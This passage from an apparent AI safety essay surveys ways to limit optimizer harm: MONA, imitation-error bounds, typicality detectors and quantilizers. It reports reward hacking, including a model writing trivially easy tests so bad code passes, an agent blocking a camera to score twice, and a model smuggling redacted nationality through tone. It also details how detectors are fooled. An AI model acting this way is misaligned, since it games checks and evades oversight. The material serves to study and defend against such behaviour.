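Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, produced this kind of coordination in small experiments. They define a multi-step reward hack as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The tests earned reward for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits a step with the rewards that follow it, taught the model to write correct but trivially easy tests and then poor code that passed them. The measured reward was high, but tests that the model had not written showed the code was bad.

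In another experiment, an agent pushes boxes around a small grid. It earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push two boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice. It does this only by pushing boxes, as the task requires. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) later reproduced the experiment and found that ordinary training led to this hack 91.5% of the time.

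Neither experiment used a typicality detector, but the same gap would exist if one had approved every step. Farquhar and colleagues closed it by changing what the agent optimizes. Under their method, MONA, the agent maximizes only the reward for its current step, which includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. A step that only sets up a later trick then gains the agent nothing, unless the overseer mistakes it for a useful one. With MONA, camera blocking in the reproduction fell to zero. The k^T rule describes how far a system could drift if it coordinated all its steps, and training that doesn't reward coordination gives the system much less reason to coordinate them.

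MONA doesn't stop a hack that fits into a single step, such as code that lists the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to make each step as large as they can accurately evaluate. Longer steps leave less room for coordination between steps, but they are harder to judge.

### Errors that compound without a search

Steps can add up to a bad outcome even when nothing is searching for a loophole. In imitation learning, a system learns to act by copying an expert's recorded behaviour. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that small errors compound, because the learner's actions affect which situations it meets next. After one mistake, it may face situations the expert never encountered, so it has no recorded behaviour to copy.

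Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Here J is the expected total cost over T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and ε is the learner's average error rate in the situations the expert meets. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the extra cost can reach 10. In the worst case, all the learner's errors fall on the first step, where it has a 10% chance of a mistake, and a mistake there adds a cost of 1 at that step and every later one. If each mistake added a cost only at the step where it happened, the extra cost would be 0.1.

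A step detector's error rate can mislead designers in the same way. If they measure it in ordinary situations, it is a poor guide to how often the detector will err after the first odd step. For imitation, Ross and colleagues proposed letting the learner act, asking the expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches, and training on those answers as well. The extra loss then grows roughly in proportion to T, provided that the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps. Designers could likewise train a detector on the states that their optimizer reaches, although a stronger optimizer may reach different ones.

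Later results are mixed. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the number of demonstrations needn't grow with the length of the task if the learner trains with a logarithmic loss, which penalizes it for giving the expert's action a low probability. The proof assumes, among other things, that the total reward has a fixed range and that the set of candidate policies contains the expert's and is not too complex. The result suits discrete choices such as words. For continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the errors of a smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. In one of their simulations, random actions eventually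 did better than every learned policy. Policies that committed to four or eight actions at a time stayed closer to the expert than those that chose one at a time.

The failures of real agents also don't follow a smooth curve. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, describes a simulated vending-machine business in which capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went wrong and rarely recovered. Multiplying an average error rate by the number of steps would miss this pattern, so designers also need to test complete runs.

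### Checking the outcome directly

If typical steps can lead to an atypical outcome, it seems natural to check the outcome, which also avoids rejecting good but unusual steps. The Go program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who later understood that it was brilliant. A detector trained on human moves might well have rejected it, but an outcome check would only have needed to establish who won. Go defines winning exactly, however, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that when a reward may be wrong, people can't generally tell a brilliant strategy they don't understand from a bad one that the reward fails to penalize.

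To prevent a bad outcome, a check usually has to run before the system acts, so it judges a prediction. Suppose a model's error for one step is at most ε, and a small difference between two states can grow by a factor of L with every step. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the error after H steps can grow roughly as

ε × L^H / (L − 1)

for L above 1. With an ε of 0.01 and an L of 1.2, that is about 0.3 after 10 steps and about 455 after 50. Not every system behaves so badly. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared several learned models of simulated physics and found exponential error growth in one of them, although its short-term predictions were fairly accurate. The error grew less in the other three. For a spinning object it even fell, probably because the object came to rest and was then easy to predict.

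An optimizer makes prediction errors more dangerous because its search can select plans whose outcomes are mispredicted. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes planners that assign high value to plans that could never succeed in reality. An outcome check permits every plan whose predicted outcome looks typical. If the model predicts an ordinary result for a plan that would actually have a terrible one, the check produces a false accept. This can happen even with a perfect detector of typical outcomes.

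Feeding outcomes back into training can also undo the protection that step checks give. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them. In the data, knowing the nationality helped the model decide correctly. When the researchers rated each rewrite by scoring the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it, the rewriting model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. It did not learn to do this when they rated each step independently of the result.

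### Causes and observations

An outcome check must also cover the causes of what the sensors record, as Arbital argues for burritos. In the grid experiment, once a box blocks the camera, the camera never registers a box entering the hole, so a check on its images would miss the problem that a check on the boxes' positions would find.

Applying the check to causes requires a model that represents boxes or burritos and not only pixels, and the designers have to know which of its variables represent them. The system also has to infer those causes from its sensors. If a poisoned burrito and a wholesome one give the same reading on every available instrument, examining the finished burrito can't distinguish them. The record of how the system made it may still show the difference, for instance if the system bought castor beans, the source of ricin. This is a good reason to check the plan even when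 the outcome is available.

Even an accurate description of the causes contains far more variables than people care about. *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* describes example burritos that all have the same level of radioactivity, though only some contain metal. A detector trained on them may rule out an ordinary burrito because its radioactivity is slightly different. It may classify a burrito full of metal nanomachines as very unnatural but still possible, because the examples varied in their metal content. The detector uses the examples to infer which features may vary, and a few burritos don't show this reliably.

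### Butterfly effects

Distant consequences are also hard to judge, because almost any act changes the far future in some way. Making a burrito, for example, delays somebody by a minute, which changes whom they meet. A detector that compares the future with ordinary futures in full detail will therefore flag every act as unprecedented, while one that compares only a few broad features will pass nearly everything, including some acts that matter.

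Taylor noticed that butterfly effects also weaken guarantees based on probability. Suppose that half of all burritos eventually change history for the better, by 1,000 units of value, and the other half change it for the worse by the same amount. Burritos made in the usual way then have an average effect of zero. A system that prints only burritos from the bad half makes each of them just twice as likely as usual, which is one bit of unnaturalness, but the average effect falls to −1,000. The guarantee on expected harm still holds but isn't reassuring, because it counts only harms, which average 500 under natural production, and allows them to double.

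To do this on purpose, the system would have to identify which burritos belong to the bad half, which may be impossible. A commenter on *Learning a concept using only positive examples* turned this into a test. The system forecasts the future with and without the burrito, and the designers measure how much the two distributions differ. If the system can't trace butterfly effects, the forecasts will be nearly the same for a harmless burrito. If they differ greatly for a few burritos, those few have a high impact. If they differ greatly for many, the system can probably trace butterfly effects, and the designers have a more general problem. The test compares whole distributions instead of single futures, so it doesn't flag every act as unprecedented. But if the system fails to foresee a disaster, the test will show no difference.

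### Where outcome checks work

Outcome checks are most reliable when the consequences arrive quickly, involve few important variables, and can be measured before they do any harm. A laboratory can test a burrito for a list of known poisons before anyone eats it. Engineers can run a program on an isolated computer before they release it, and a proof checker can verify a mathematical result exactly. In each case a measurement replaces the prediction, so the optimizer has no forecasting errors to exploit.

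The measurement still has to cover what people want. *The Horizon Gap* cites an audit of a programming benchmark in which 31% of the fixes counted as successful had passed only because the tests were too weak. In another 33%, the issue report or its comments already contained the solution. The survey concludes that checks on final results become less informative as tasks get longer, because there are more ways to satisfy a check without solving the problem. It also helps if the optimizer has no part in the measurement. In the programming experiment, separate tests exposed the bad code that the model's self-written tests missed.

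Designers can sometimes divide a long job into stages that each end in a measurable result, and wait for that result before starting the next stage. But limits on stages multiply just as limits on steps do. If each of ten stages may make its result up to 10 times likelier than usual, the whole sequence of results can become 10^10 times likelier, so the designers still need a limit that covers the entire job.

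## Choose a typicality detector and learn what it does not model

Whether designers judge steps, plans or outcomes, they need a model that scores how typical each option is. Most of the evidence about such models comes from out-of-distribution detection, where a system tries to detect inputs from a different source than its training data. The inputs are usually images because researchers can easily train a model on one collection and test it on another.

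### Density models

The most direct approach is to fit a probability density to the examples and reject anything whose density is low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a neural density model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers from SVHN. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and house numbers averaged 2.39, where a lower figure means a higher density. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, and a typical house number had about 2^3,300 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

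Two other types of density model made the same mistake. Glow also made it when trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, but not when trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on an identity that explains the asymmetry. Let P be the familiar distribution and Q the foreign one, and suppose the model has learned P perfectly. The average log density of familiar inputs minus that of foreign inputs is then

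KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P)

where KL is the KL divergence and H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If the foreign inputs vary much less than the familiar ones, the entropy terms can make the total negative. In the 100-feature example, take foreign outcomes whose features have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1. The divergence is about 181 and the entropy difference about −230, so the total is about −49.5. The foreign outcomes have a far higher density than ordinary ones, although the model contains no errors at all.

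### The typical set

The densest point of that distribution is its centre, where every feature is 0, yet ordinary outcomes almost never land near it. They lie about 10 away. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed accepting an input x only if its log density is close to the average:

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

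The inputs that pass make up the typical set. For 100 independent standard normal features, the condition becomes ½|100 − r²| ≤ ε, where r is the distance from the centre, so the typical set is a shell that excludes the centre.

An outcome whose first feature is 10 and whose other features are all 0 has a squared distance of exactly 100, so the left side is zero and the outcome gets the most typical score possible on this test. But its first feature, the one the proxy rewards, is 10 standard deviations from the mean. If the designers set ε to pass 99% of ordinary outcomes, the optimizer can push that feature to about 11.7. That is slightly further than the 11.65 it reached in the full ball, because this test also rejects some outcomes near the centre and so must reject fewer far from it to pass 99%.

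The test caught many of the foreign images that raw density had missed, though mostly in batches. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten. An optimizer may produce only one option, leaving the test no batch to examine. When Glow was trained on celebrity faces, the densities of CIFAR-10 photographs overlapped so closely with those of the faces that no threshold could separate them reliably.

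Kim and Yoon's newer results show that these tests still perform unevenly. The table gives the probability that a detector ranks a random foreign image as stranger than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Familiar images, then foreign ones | Density | Typical set, by distance | Typical set, by entropy | SPEM | Similarity alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.026 | 0.934 | 0.887 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
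| CIFAR-10, celebrity faces | 0.635 | 0.378 | 0.363 | 0.983 | 0.989 |
| Digits, clothing | 0.979 | 0.006 | 0.969 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Kim and Yoon's own method, SPEM, compares each image with stored examples, using features from a network pretrained on a large, general image collection. It then adds more noise to the less similar images and measures the density of the result. A version that discarded the image and kept only the noise did about as well, and so did the similarity score without a density model. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the pretrained features, and Kim and Yoon don't claim that SPEM beats similarity alone.

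*Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also reports that density models still lag behind dedicated discriminative ones. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that the main repairs all base their decision on one or a few numbers computed from density. An optimizer constrained by one such number can still move in every direction that doesn't change it.

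### Why a perfect density is not enough

Even a perfect density model cannot determine which outcomes are typical without further assumptions, because density depends on the choice of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) proved this in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*.

Suppose tortillas have diameters spread evenly between 10 and 30 centimetres. The probability density over diameter is then the same for every size, but the density over area is only a third as high for the widest tortillas as for the narrowest, because the same small increase in diameter adds three times as much area. Even if two detectors both model these tortillas perfectly, one that uses density over area will reject wide tortillas first, while density over diameter gives no basis for rejecting any size before another.

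Le Lan and Dinh showed that, for continuous data whose density is positive everywhere, a reversible change of coordinates can make the density uniform. Neither a density threshold nor a typical-set test can then tell any two points apart. Another change of coordinates can give each point almost any density the designer likes. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

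Nobody picks coordinates to be this awkward, but cameras and file formats also impose coordinates that have little to do with what people care about. One way out is to score options by the ratio of two densities, familiar over foreign, since a change of coordinates affects both equally. The designers then have to say how foreign options are distributed, which is the thing they don't know. (The limit k on how much likelier a system may make each step is also a ratio, so it doesn't have this problem. It compares the system with ordinary behaviour, and both distributions can be known.)

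Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found the same conflict in practice. They fitted a density to an image classifier's features, and detection of out-of-distribution images steadily improved as they deliberately made the fit worse in stages.

### Learned features

Many detectors measure distance in a neural network's learned features. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to departures in features that normally vary little. In the 100-feature example it equals the distance from the centre, so it gives the same ball as before.

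A real network's features may also omit what matters. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. Training had never required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats, and the distance score separated dogs from familiar images with a probability of 0.537, barely better than chance.

Larger models improve detection, but slowly. To see how well any detector could do with a given set of features, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on both the familiar and the foreign images. On a hard pairing, this classifier still had more than 5% error using features from the largest model they tried, which was trained on internet-scale data. Ordinary detectors did worse, partly because they counted features irrelevant to the difference. Keeping only the most useful features improved the distance score by more than 10 percentage points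 on average. But the best features for finding one foreign collection made the detector worse at finding others, so designers can't choose them without knowing which kind of foreign images they need to detect.

### Disagreement and prediction error

An ensemble is a set of models trained separately on the same examples. Its members should agree on familiar options and may disagree elsewhere, so the designers can reject options on which they disagree. (The same idea applied to reward models is a check on the proxy and not on typicality.)

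Agreement among the ensemble's members doesn't prove that an input is familiar. If the training examples determine a rule precisely, every member learns it and applies it to unfamiliar inputs too. Li and colleagues make this argument for any method that measures a model's uncertainty about its own parameters. In a small experiment, they trained a classifier on increasing amounts of familiar data, and it got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as that uncertainty shrank. With unlimited data, the ensemble's members might agree about every input, even a burrito unlike any that people have seen.

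Other detectors use prediction error. The designers choose a target, such as the output of a fixed network with random weights, and train a second network to predict it on familiar inputs. A large error on a new option suggests that the option is unfamiliar. This works only if the second network generalizes badly to unfamiliar inputs. If the target is a simple linear function of the 100 features, a linear predictor will learn it exactly, and the error will be zero even for an outcome whose first feature is 1,000. A harder target makes that less likely but doesn't guarantee a large error on any particular unfamiliar option. Li and colleagues tested a related score on a diffusion transformer, an image generator that learns to predict the noise added to pictures, and found that its error did not pick out foreign images.

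Taylor and colleagues raised a similar doubt in 2016 about autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder may represent some odd inputs as ordinary ones.

### Average detection and the worst accepted option

Suppose we test the ball-shaped detector on foreign outcomes whose features have a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1. It rejects more than 99.9% of them. The optimizer still picks the outcome at 11.65, because that outcome is inside the permitted region. The test didn't reveal this because it had almost no chance of drawing that outcome.

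More testing gives only limited protection against a large search. If a detector correctly rejects a million strange options, the designers can be 95% confident that it wrongly accepts fewer than about 3 in a million options of that sort. A search through a billion of them could still find 3,000 that it wrongly accepts. The search also won't draw its options from the same distribution as the test. Taylor and colleagues compare this shift to spam, which changes in response to filters.

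They add that a method that is right 95% of the time is not good enough where one error could be very harmful. *Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (2010) defines the problem by its worst case, as a zero-sum game between the learner and an adversary. This is the better model of an optimizer's behaviour whenever some of the false accepts score well, even if the optimizer isn't hostile.

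Designers could collect strange examples and train the detector to reject them. Li and colleagues tried this with a network that sorted inputs into keyboards, porcupines and "anything else", using cups and skyscrapers as training examples of the third class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in the third class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A detector trained this way might similarly miss most dangerous burritos, since they presumably resemble normal burritos more than they resemble the strange examples.

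### Minimizing the accepted volume

Alex Turner's *Ambiguity Detection* and the fuller *Open-Category Classification* try to shrink the permitted region directly. Turner's training loss penalizes complexity as well as accepted volume, which stops the classifier from drawing a contorted boundary around each example. If enough examples of a new kind arrive, the penalty for misclassifying them exceeds the penalty for the extra volume, and the boundary expands to include them.

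The volume is hard to measure because there are far too many possible images to count, and random ones hardly ever look like anything. Turner notes that the calculation is exact and easy for a decision tree over discrete variables. For neural networks, he suggests compressing the images first and searching for the boundary in the smaller space, where nearly all of a region's volume lies close to its surface. He proposed a first experiment on tiny input spaces but did not report one.

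Even an ideal volume-minimizing classifier would give the optimizer the same region that led to a bad choice in the 100-feature example, because the ball of radius 11.65 is the smallest region that contains 99% of ordinary outcomes. The part of the ball where the first feature exceeds 4 takes up only about 0.02% of its volume, so cutting it off would barely reduce the volume penalty. The method would improve on a rule like "all odd numbers", which has no limit, but a small region can still extend far in one direction. Volume, like density, also depends on the choice of coordinates.

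### The radioactive burrito

Examples can also share a feature by accident. In *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, Stuart Armstrong imagines that a distant gamma-ray burst raised the carbon-14 level in every example burrito, and that the level has dropped by the time the system starts cooking.

He was answering Taylor's measure of unnaturalness, which for a set f of feasible burritos is

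−log P(B ∈ f)

where B is a burrito drawn at random from the learned distribution. If no feasible burrito has enough carbon-14, this probability is zero and the measure is infinite. Now give the system more options, including burritos full of nanomachines that filter out ordinary carbon until the proportion of carbon-14 is right. Because some of the examples contained scraps of tin foil, the learned distribution gives these burritos a tiny probability. The measure becomes finite. Adding nanomachines has made the feasible set look more natural.

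Taylor objected that such burritos would still be very unnatural, since natural ones contain no nanomachines. Armstrong agreed and conceded that he might have chosen a better example, but replied that the nanomachine burritos were not ruled out, whereas all normal burritos were. Taylor's objection holds if the designers set a fixed limit. If the limit is 10 bits, for example, a nanomachine burrito at 100 bits fails and the system makes nothing. Armstrong's example still counts against a system that takes the least unnatural option available, and against designers who keep loosening the limit until something passes.

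### Rejecting whatever is unique

Arbital suggests excluding any option that is the only one with the property the search wants, which targets the optimizer more directly. In the 100-feature example, the outcome at 11.65 is the only permitted one with the highest score, so the rule rejects it.

Some option always has the highest score. If there are finitely many options, rejecting the unique best one makes the runner-up the unique best, so the rule rejects that too, and so on until nothing is left. Arbital warns about another property, having been planned by the AI, which would likewise rule out every plan. The designers therefore have to specify which properties count. Arbital would define this relative to the AI's own model of the world and its concepts, which leaves open how to exclude the properties that the act of choosing creates.

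A milder version of the uniqueness test avoids the regress. The designers can check how often ordinary outcomes score at least as high as an option, and reject the option if fewer than about 1 in 32,000 do. Because the base distribution is fixed, the comparison doesn't change when the optimizer makes its choice. In the 100-feature example, this rule is equivalent to capping the first feature at 4.

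### A cap on what the proxy rewards

That cap rejects about 0.003% of ordinary outcomes and removes the problem. The optimizer sets the first feature to 4, which gives a value of 4, the highest any outcome can have. A better density model could not have achieved this, because the density was already perfect.

The designers need to know what to cap. Capping all 100 features at 4 rejects only 0.3% of ordinary outcomes and works if the proxy rewards only one of them. But if the proxy is the sum of the features divided by 10, the optimizer still gets a score of 11.65 inside the ball. To hold every combination of this kind to 4, the designers would have to shrink the ball's radius to 4, and only about 2 in 10^23 ordinary outcomes lie that close to the centre.

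Designers usually have the proxy, even when it is a learned model they can't interpret, so they can cap its score without knowing where it goes wrong. The highest score among 10,000 ordinary outcomes is typically about 3.85, and a cap there works in both versions of the example. This seems to be the best case for stronger detectors, and it takes little effort to try.

It can still fail if the optimizer can reach an ordinary score in a strange way. Suppose the true value is the first feature, and the proxy is the sum of the first two features divided by the square root of 2. Among ordinary outcomes with a score of 4, the first feature averages about 2.8. But within the ball, the first feature can be anywhere from −4.9 to 10.6 at that score, and under a cap of 4 all these outcomes tie for the highest permitted score. If the optimizer breaks the tie by some other criterion, such as which feature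 is easier to raise, and that favors the second feature, it may well choose an outcome with a true value of −4.9.

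## Draw at random from the better options instead of taking the best

A cap on the proxy score leaves many options tied for the top score, and the optimizer may still pick a terrible one. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which draws at random from the better-scoring part of ordinary behaviour. She proved a limit on the harm this can do, which holds even if nobody can say what the harm would be.

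### How a quantilizer chooses

The designers supply a fraction q between 0 and 1 and a base distribution D, where D(a) is the probability that ordinary behaviour produces option a. The quantilizer then does the following.

1. It ranks all the options by U, with the best first.
2. It goes down the list, adding up their base probabilities, until the total reaches q.
3. It draws one of the options it has passed, giving each a probability of D(a)/q.

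If the last option would push the total above q, the quantilizer counts only the part of that option's probability that fits. When q is 1, it imitates ordinary behaviour, and as q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer over everything D can produce.

Suppose 90% of ordinary plans score 1, 9.9% score 5 and 0.1% score 10. With q at 0.1, the quantilizer draws at random from the best tenth. It has a 99% chance of drawing a plan that scores 5 and a 1% chance of drawing one that scores 10.

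The cauldron agent that accepted any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999 also did not maximize. But nothing controlled which acceptable plan it took, so it could still flood the workshop. MIRI discusses another objection to such agents, which is that they could build a maximizer to do the job for them. A quantilizer could do either only if D, which describes ordinary behaviour, gives it some probability, and then with at most 1/q times that probability.

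### The harm bound

Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks option a. Step 3 guarantees that

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all options gives

expected cost under Q ≤ (expected cost under D)/q

With q at 0.01, the quantilizer does at most 100 times as much expected harm as ordinary behaviour. If c is 1 for some bad event and 0 otherwise, then by the same bound the event becomes at most 100 times as likely. The designers never have to write down c, which helps greatly when nobody can write down V either.

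The bound comes from the "bits of unnaturalness" in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*. Taylor imagined a machine that can print only some of the burritos in a learned distribution. If the machine draws from the printable ones, and all of those contain hostile nanomachines, it will certainly print a dangerous burrito. The learning method she assumed never gives any burrito a probability of exactly zero, so the machine will always have something to print. Her measure reveals the problem because it assigns more bits to drawing only from the printable burritos when they are rarer in the natural distribution.

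A quantilizer also restricts the distribution to a subset, but it chooses the subset by score. It uses at most log₂(1/q) bits, which is about 10 when q is 0.001 and 20 when q is one in a million. So the measure that Taylor first used to judge a given distribution became a limit within which the system scores as high as it can.

The budget also blocks harmless novelty. Taylor pointed out that every new way of making burritos produces burritos that older methods would hardly ever have made. A system with a small budget may therefore have to copy natural burritos almost exactly, and she saw no clear way to tell safe departures from unsafe ones.

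### Why no other rule does better

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score of any rule that keeps expected cost to at most 1/q times the base cost for every non-negative cost function.

If a rule gives some option a probability above D(a)/q, then under a cost function that is positive for that option and zero for every other, the rule's expected cost is more than 1/q times the base cost, which breaks the requirement. So every rule that meets the requirement must keep each option's probability at or below D(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest average score within those limits by giving the best option as much probability as the limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

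The theorem assumes that the designers know nothing about where the costs lie and that an adversary could have placed them. Designers who know something about the costs may be able to improve on a quantilizer. According to an answer to the forum question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, it can be best to discard the very highest scores too if the proxy gets worse fast enough toward the top.

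### The 100-feature example again

In the 100-feature example, the proxy is the first feature and is accurate only up to 4. A maximizer confined to the permitted ball chose an outcome worth −3.65. A quantilizer would instead draw from ordinary outcomes, with no detector. Across ordinary outcomes, the proxy overstates true value by about 0.000014 on average.

| q | Average proxy score | Average true value | Average overstatement | Limit from the theorem |
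| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.00014 | 0.00014 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 3.35 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 3.82 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.00001 | 4.48 | 3.52 | 0.96 | 1.4 |
| 0.000001 | 4.95 | 3.05 | 1.90 | 14.3 |

With q at 0.001, the quantilizer gets most of the available value and loses almost nothing to the proxy's error. The best q is about 0.00006, which gives an average true value of 3.84 out of a possible 4. Designers wouldn't know the best q, but in this example they can be far off without much damage. The average true value falls below that of a random draw only when q is less than about 2 in 10^15.

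In the first three rows, the overstatement equals the theorem's limit because every outcome with a first feature above 4 is in the selected part. The quantilizer therefore makes all of the harm 1/q times as likely.

If the designers also discard every outcome above 4, the average true value barely changes at these settings. It rises from 3.82 to 3.84 at a q of 0.0001. At 0.001 it falls from 3.35 to 3.34, because outcomes just above 4 are still worth nearly 4.

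### Why the boundary argument loses its force

An optimizer that picks a single option gives it a probability of 1. If ordinary behaviour produces that option once in 10^31 tries, the optimizer has made it 10^31 times as likely, and a harm that was too rare to matter in the base distribution becomes certain. In a continuous space, where any exact option has a base probability of zero, the factor is infinite. Carey concludes that, in such a space, there is no limit on the losses from systems that add a proxy score to a score for resembling demonstrations and take the option with the highest total.

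A quantilizer can't concentrate on one option in this way. If a false accept has base probability p, the quantilizer chooses it with probability at most p/q, however high its score. With q at 0.001, outcomes as extreme as the maximizer's choice in the 100-feature example still turn up only about once in 10^28 draws. The other 99 features, which the maximizer set to 0, vary as they always do.

The quantilizer still selects a maximum on a boundary, but now over probability distributions. It gives nearly every option either zero probability or 1/q times its usual probability. That extreme is tolerable because the designers choose the multiplier themselves and don't have to discover where the detector fails.

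### Best-of-N has the same bound

Best-of-N draws N samples from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It can return option a only if at least one of the N draws produced it, and the probability of that is at most N × D(a). So N takes the place of 1/q, and the expected cost is at most N times the base cost. (KL divergence, the more common measure for best-of-N, is an average and puts no such limit on each option.)

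In the 100-feature example, best-of-1,000 scores 3.24 on average, and a quantilizer with a q of 0.001 scores 3.37. Both make any outcome at most 1,000 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so by the optimality theorem the quantilizer's average must be at least as high.

The two methods differ more when designers add computing power. A larger N loosens the limit on best-of-N, while a quantilizer can use the extra samples to estimate its cutoff more accurately without changing q. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) analyses a selector that does this for language models. It draws N responses, keeps the best N/M by proxy score and returns one of those at random, so it is effectively a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

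Their measure of success is the win rate, the probability that the true reward ranks the selected response above a random one from the base model, with ties counting half. Suppose the proxy and the true reward disagree on a fraction ε of pairs of ordinary responses. With a very large N, their proof implies that

win rate ≥ 1 − 1/(2M) − Mε

As selection gets stricter, the term 1/(2M) shrinks, but Mε, the loss from relying on the proxy, grows. If the proxy is wrong about one pair in a thousand, an M of 10 guarantees a win rate of 94%, an M of 22 about 95.5%, and an M of 100 only 89.5%. An M of 1,000 guarantees nothing. For a fixed M, drawing more samples doesn't weaken the guarantee.

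Sriraman and Block also proved that best-of-N does about as well if designers tune N. Designers still have to choose M for their selector, so they expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice unless people need performance that doesn't fall as N grows. However, a win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a catastrophe alike as one loss. They show that having few disagreements over pairs of responses doesn't, in general, limit the loss of expected true reward. For rare disasters, the bound on expected cost is the one that matters.

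LessWrong's reference entry *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems too pessimistic for a language model that can produce a few thousand responses with little compute, but it is fair for systems that must search. If q is one in a million, a system that only samples needs about a million draws to find one option that qualifies.

### What the base distribution contains

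The bound scales with the harm already in the base distribution. Suppose ordinary behaviour causes some disaster once in a billion tries and q is 0.001. The quantilizer may then cause it as often as once in a million tries. At 1,000 requests a day, that would average one disaster about every 2.7 years. To be 95% confident that the base rate is no higher than one in a billion, the designers would need about 3 billion examples without a disaster.

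This calculation assumes that each request can go wrong by itself. If a disaster needs several choices to fit together, the multipliers for separate draws multiply together, as they did for step-by-step limits, so the designers have to apply q to the whole series of choices.

Usually the base distribution is a learned model of people's behaviour, so the theorem compares the quantilizer with the model rather than with people. Suppose one in a thousand of the model's outputs is nonsense that no person would produce, and the proxy scores this nonsense above everything else. A quantilizer with a q of 0.001 will then draw only nonsense. An error rate of 0.1% is low for an imitator, but the quantilizer selects from the small part of the distribution where those errors can be concentrated. In general, if the model makes an option r times as likely as people do, the quantilizer can make it r/q times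 as likely as people do. If people would never choose the option, their behaviour sets no limit on how likely the quantilizer is to choose it.

A model that can predict a person's next action almost with certainty leaves the quantilizer only one option. The quantilizer would then be as safe as that person, but no better at the task.

Designers also have to decide whether the agent should draw from policies or from states of the world. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study agents whose reward signal is wrong in a few states. If there are many ways to reach one such state, most high-scoring policies may pass through it, and a random draw among them would then probably still lead there. They therefore make the agent draw at random from the states that supply reward, then follow a policy for getting reward from the state it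 drew.

In the simplest setting, the agent can visit every state and stay wherever it likes, and it picks a state at random from all those whose observed reward is above a threshold. If at most 0.1% of states have a wrong observed reward, the agent's average true reward falls short of the best possible by at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the same conditions, an ordinary reward maximizer can lose nearly all the true reward it could have earned. The proof also assumes that high true rewards are plentiful. For example, at least half of all states might have a true reward above 0.5, and at least a tenth above 0.9.

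### When high scores come only with harm

No choice of q helps if all the high-scoring options are bad. In the earlier example of plans that score 1, 5 and 10, suppose the plans that score 1 or 5 are worth exactly their scores, while those that score 10 are worth −100. The middle column gives the average true value for this mixture. The last column gives it for a mixture in which more plans that score 1 replace those that score 5.

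| q | With the plans that score 5 | Without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 3.95 | −0.01 |
| 0.01 | −5.5 | −9.1 |
| 0.001 | −100 | −100 |

With the middle group present, a q of 0.1 works well, but 0.01 is already too strict because harmful plans make up a tenth of the remaining plans. Without that group, every reduction of q makes the results worse. The harm bound holds in all these cases, but at a q of 0.001 it allows 1,000 times the base level of harm, and the actual harm reaches that limit.

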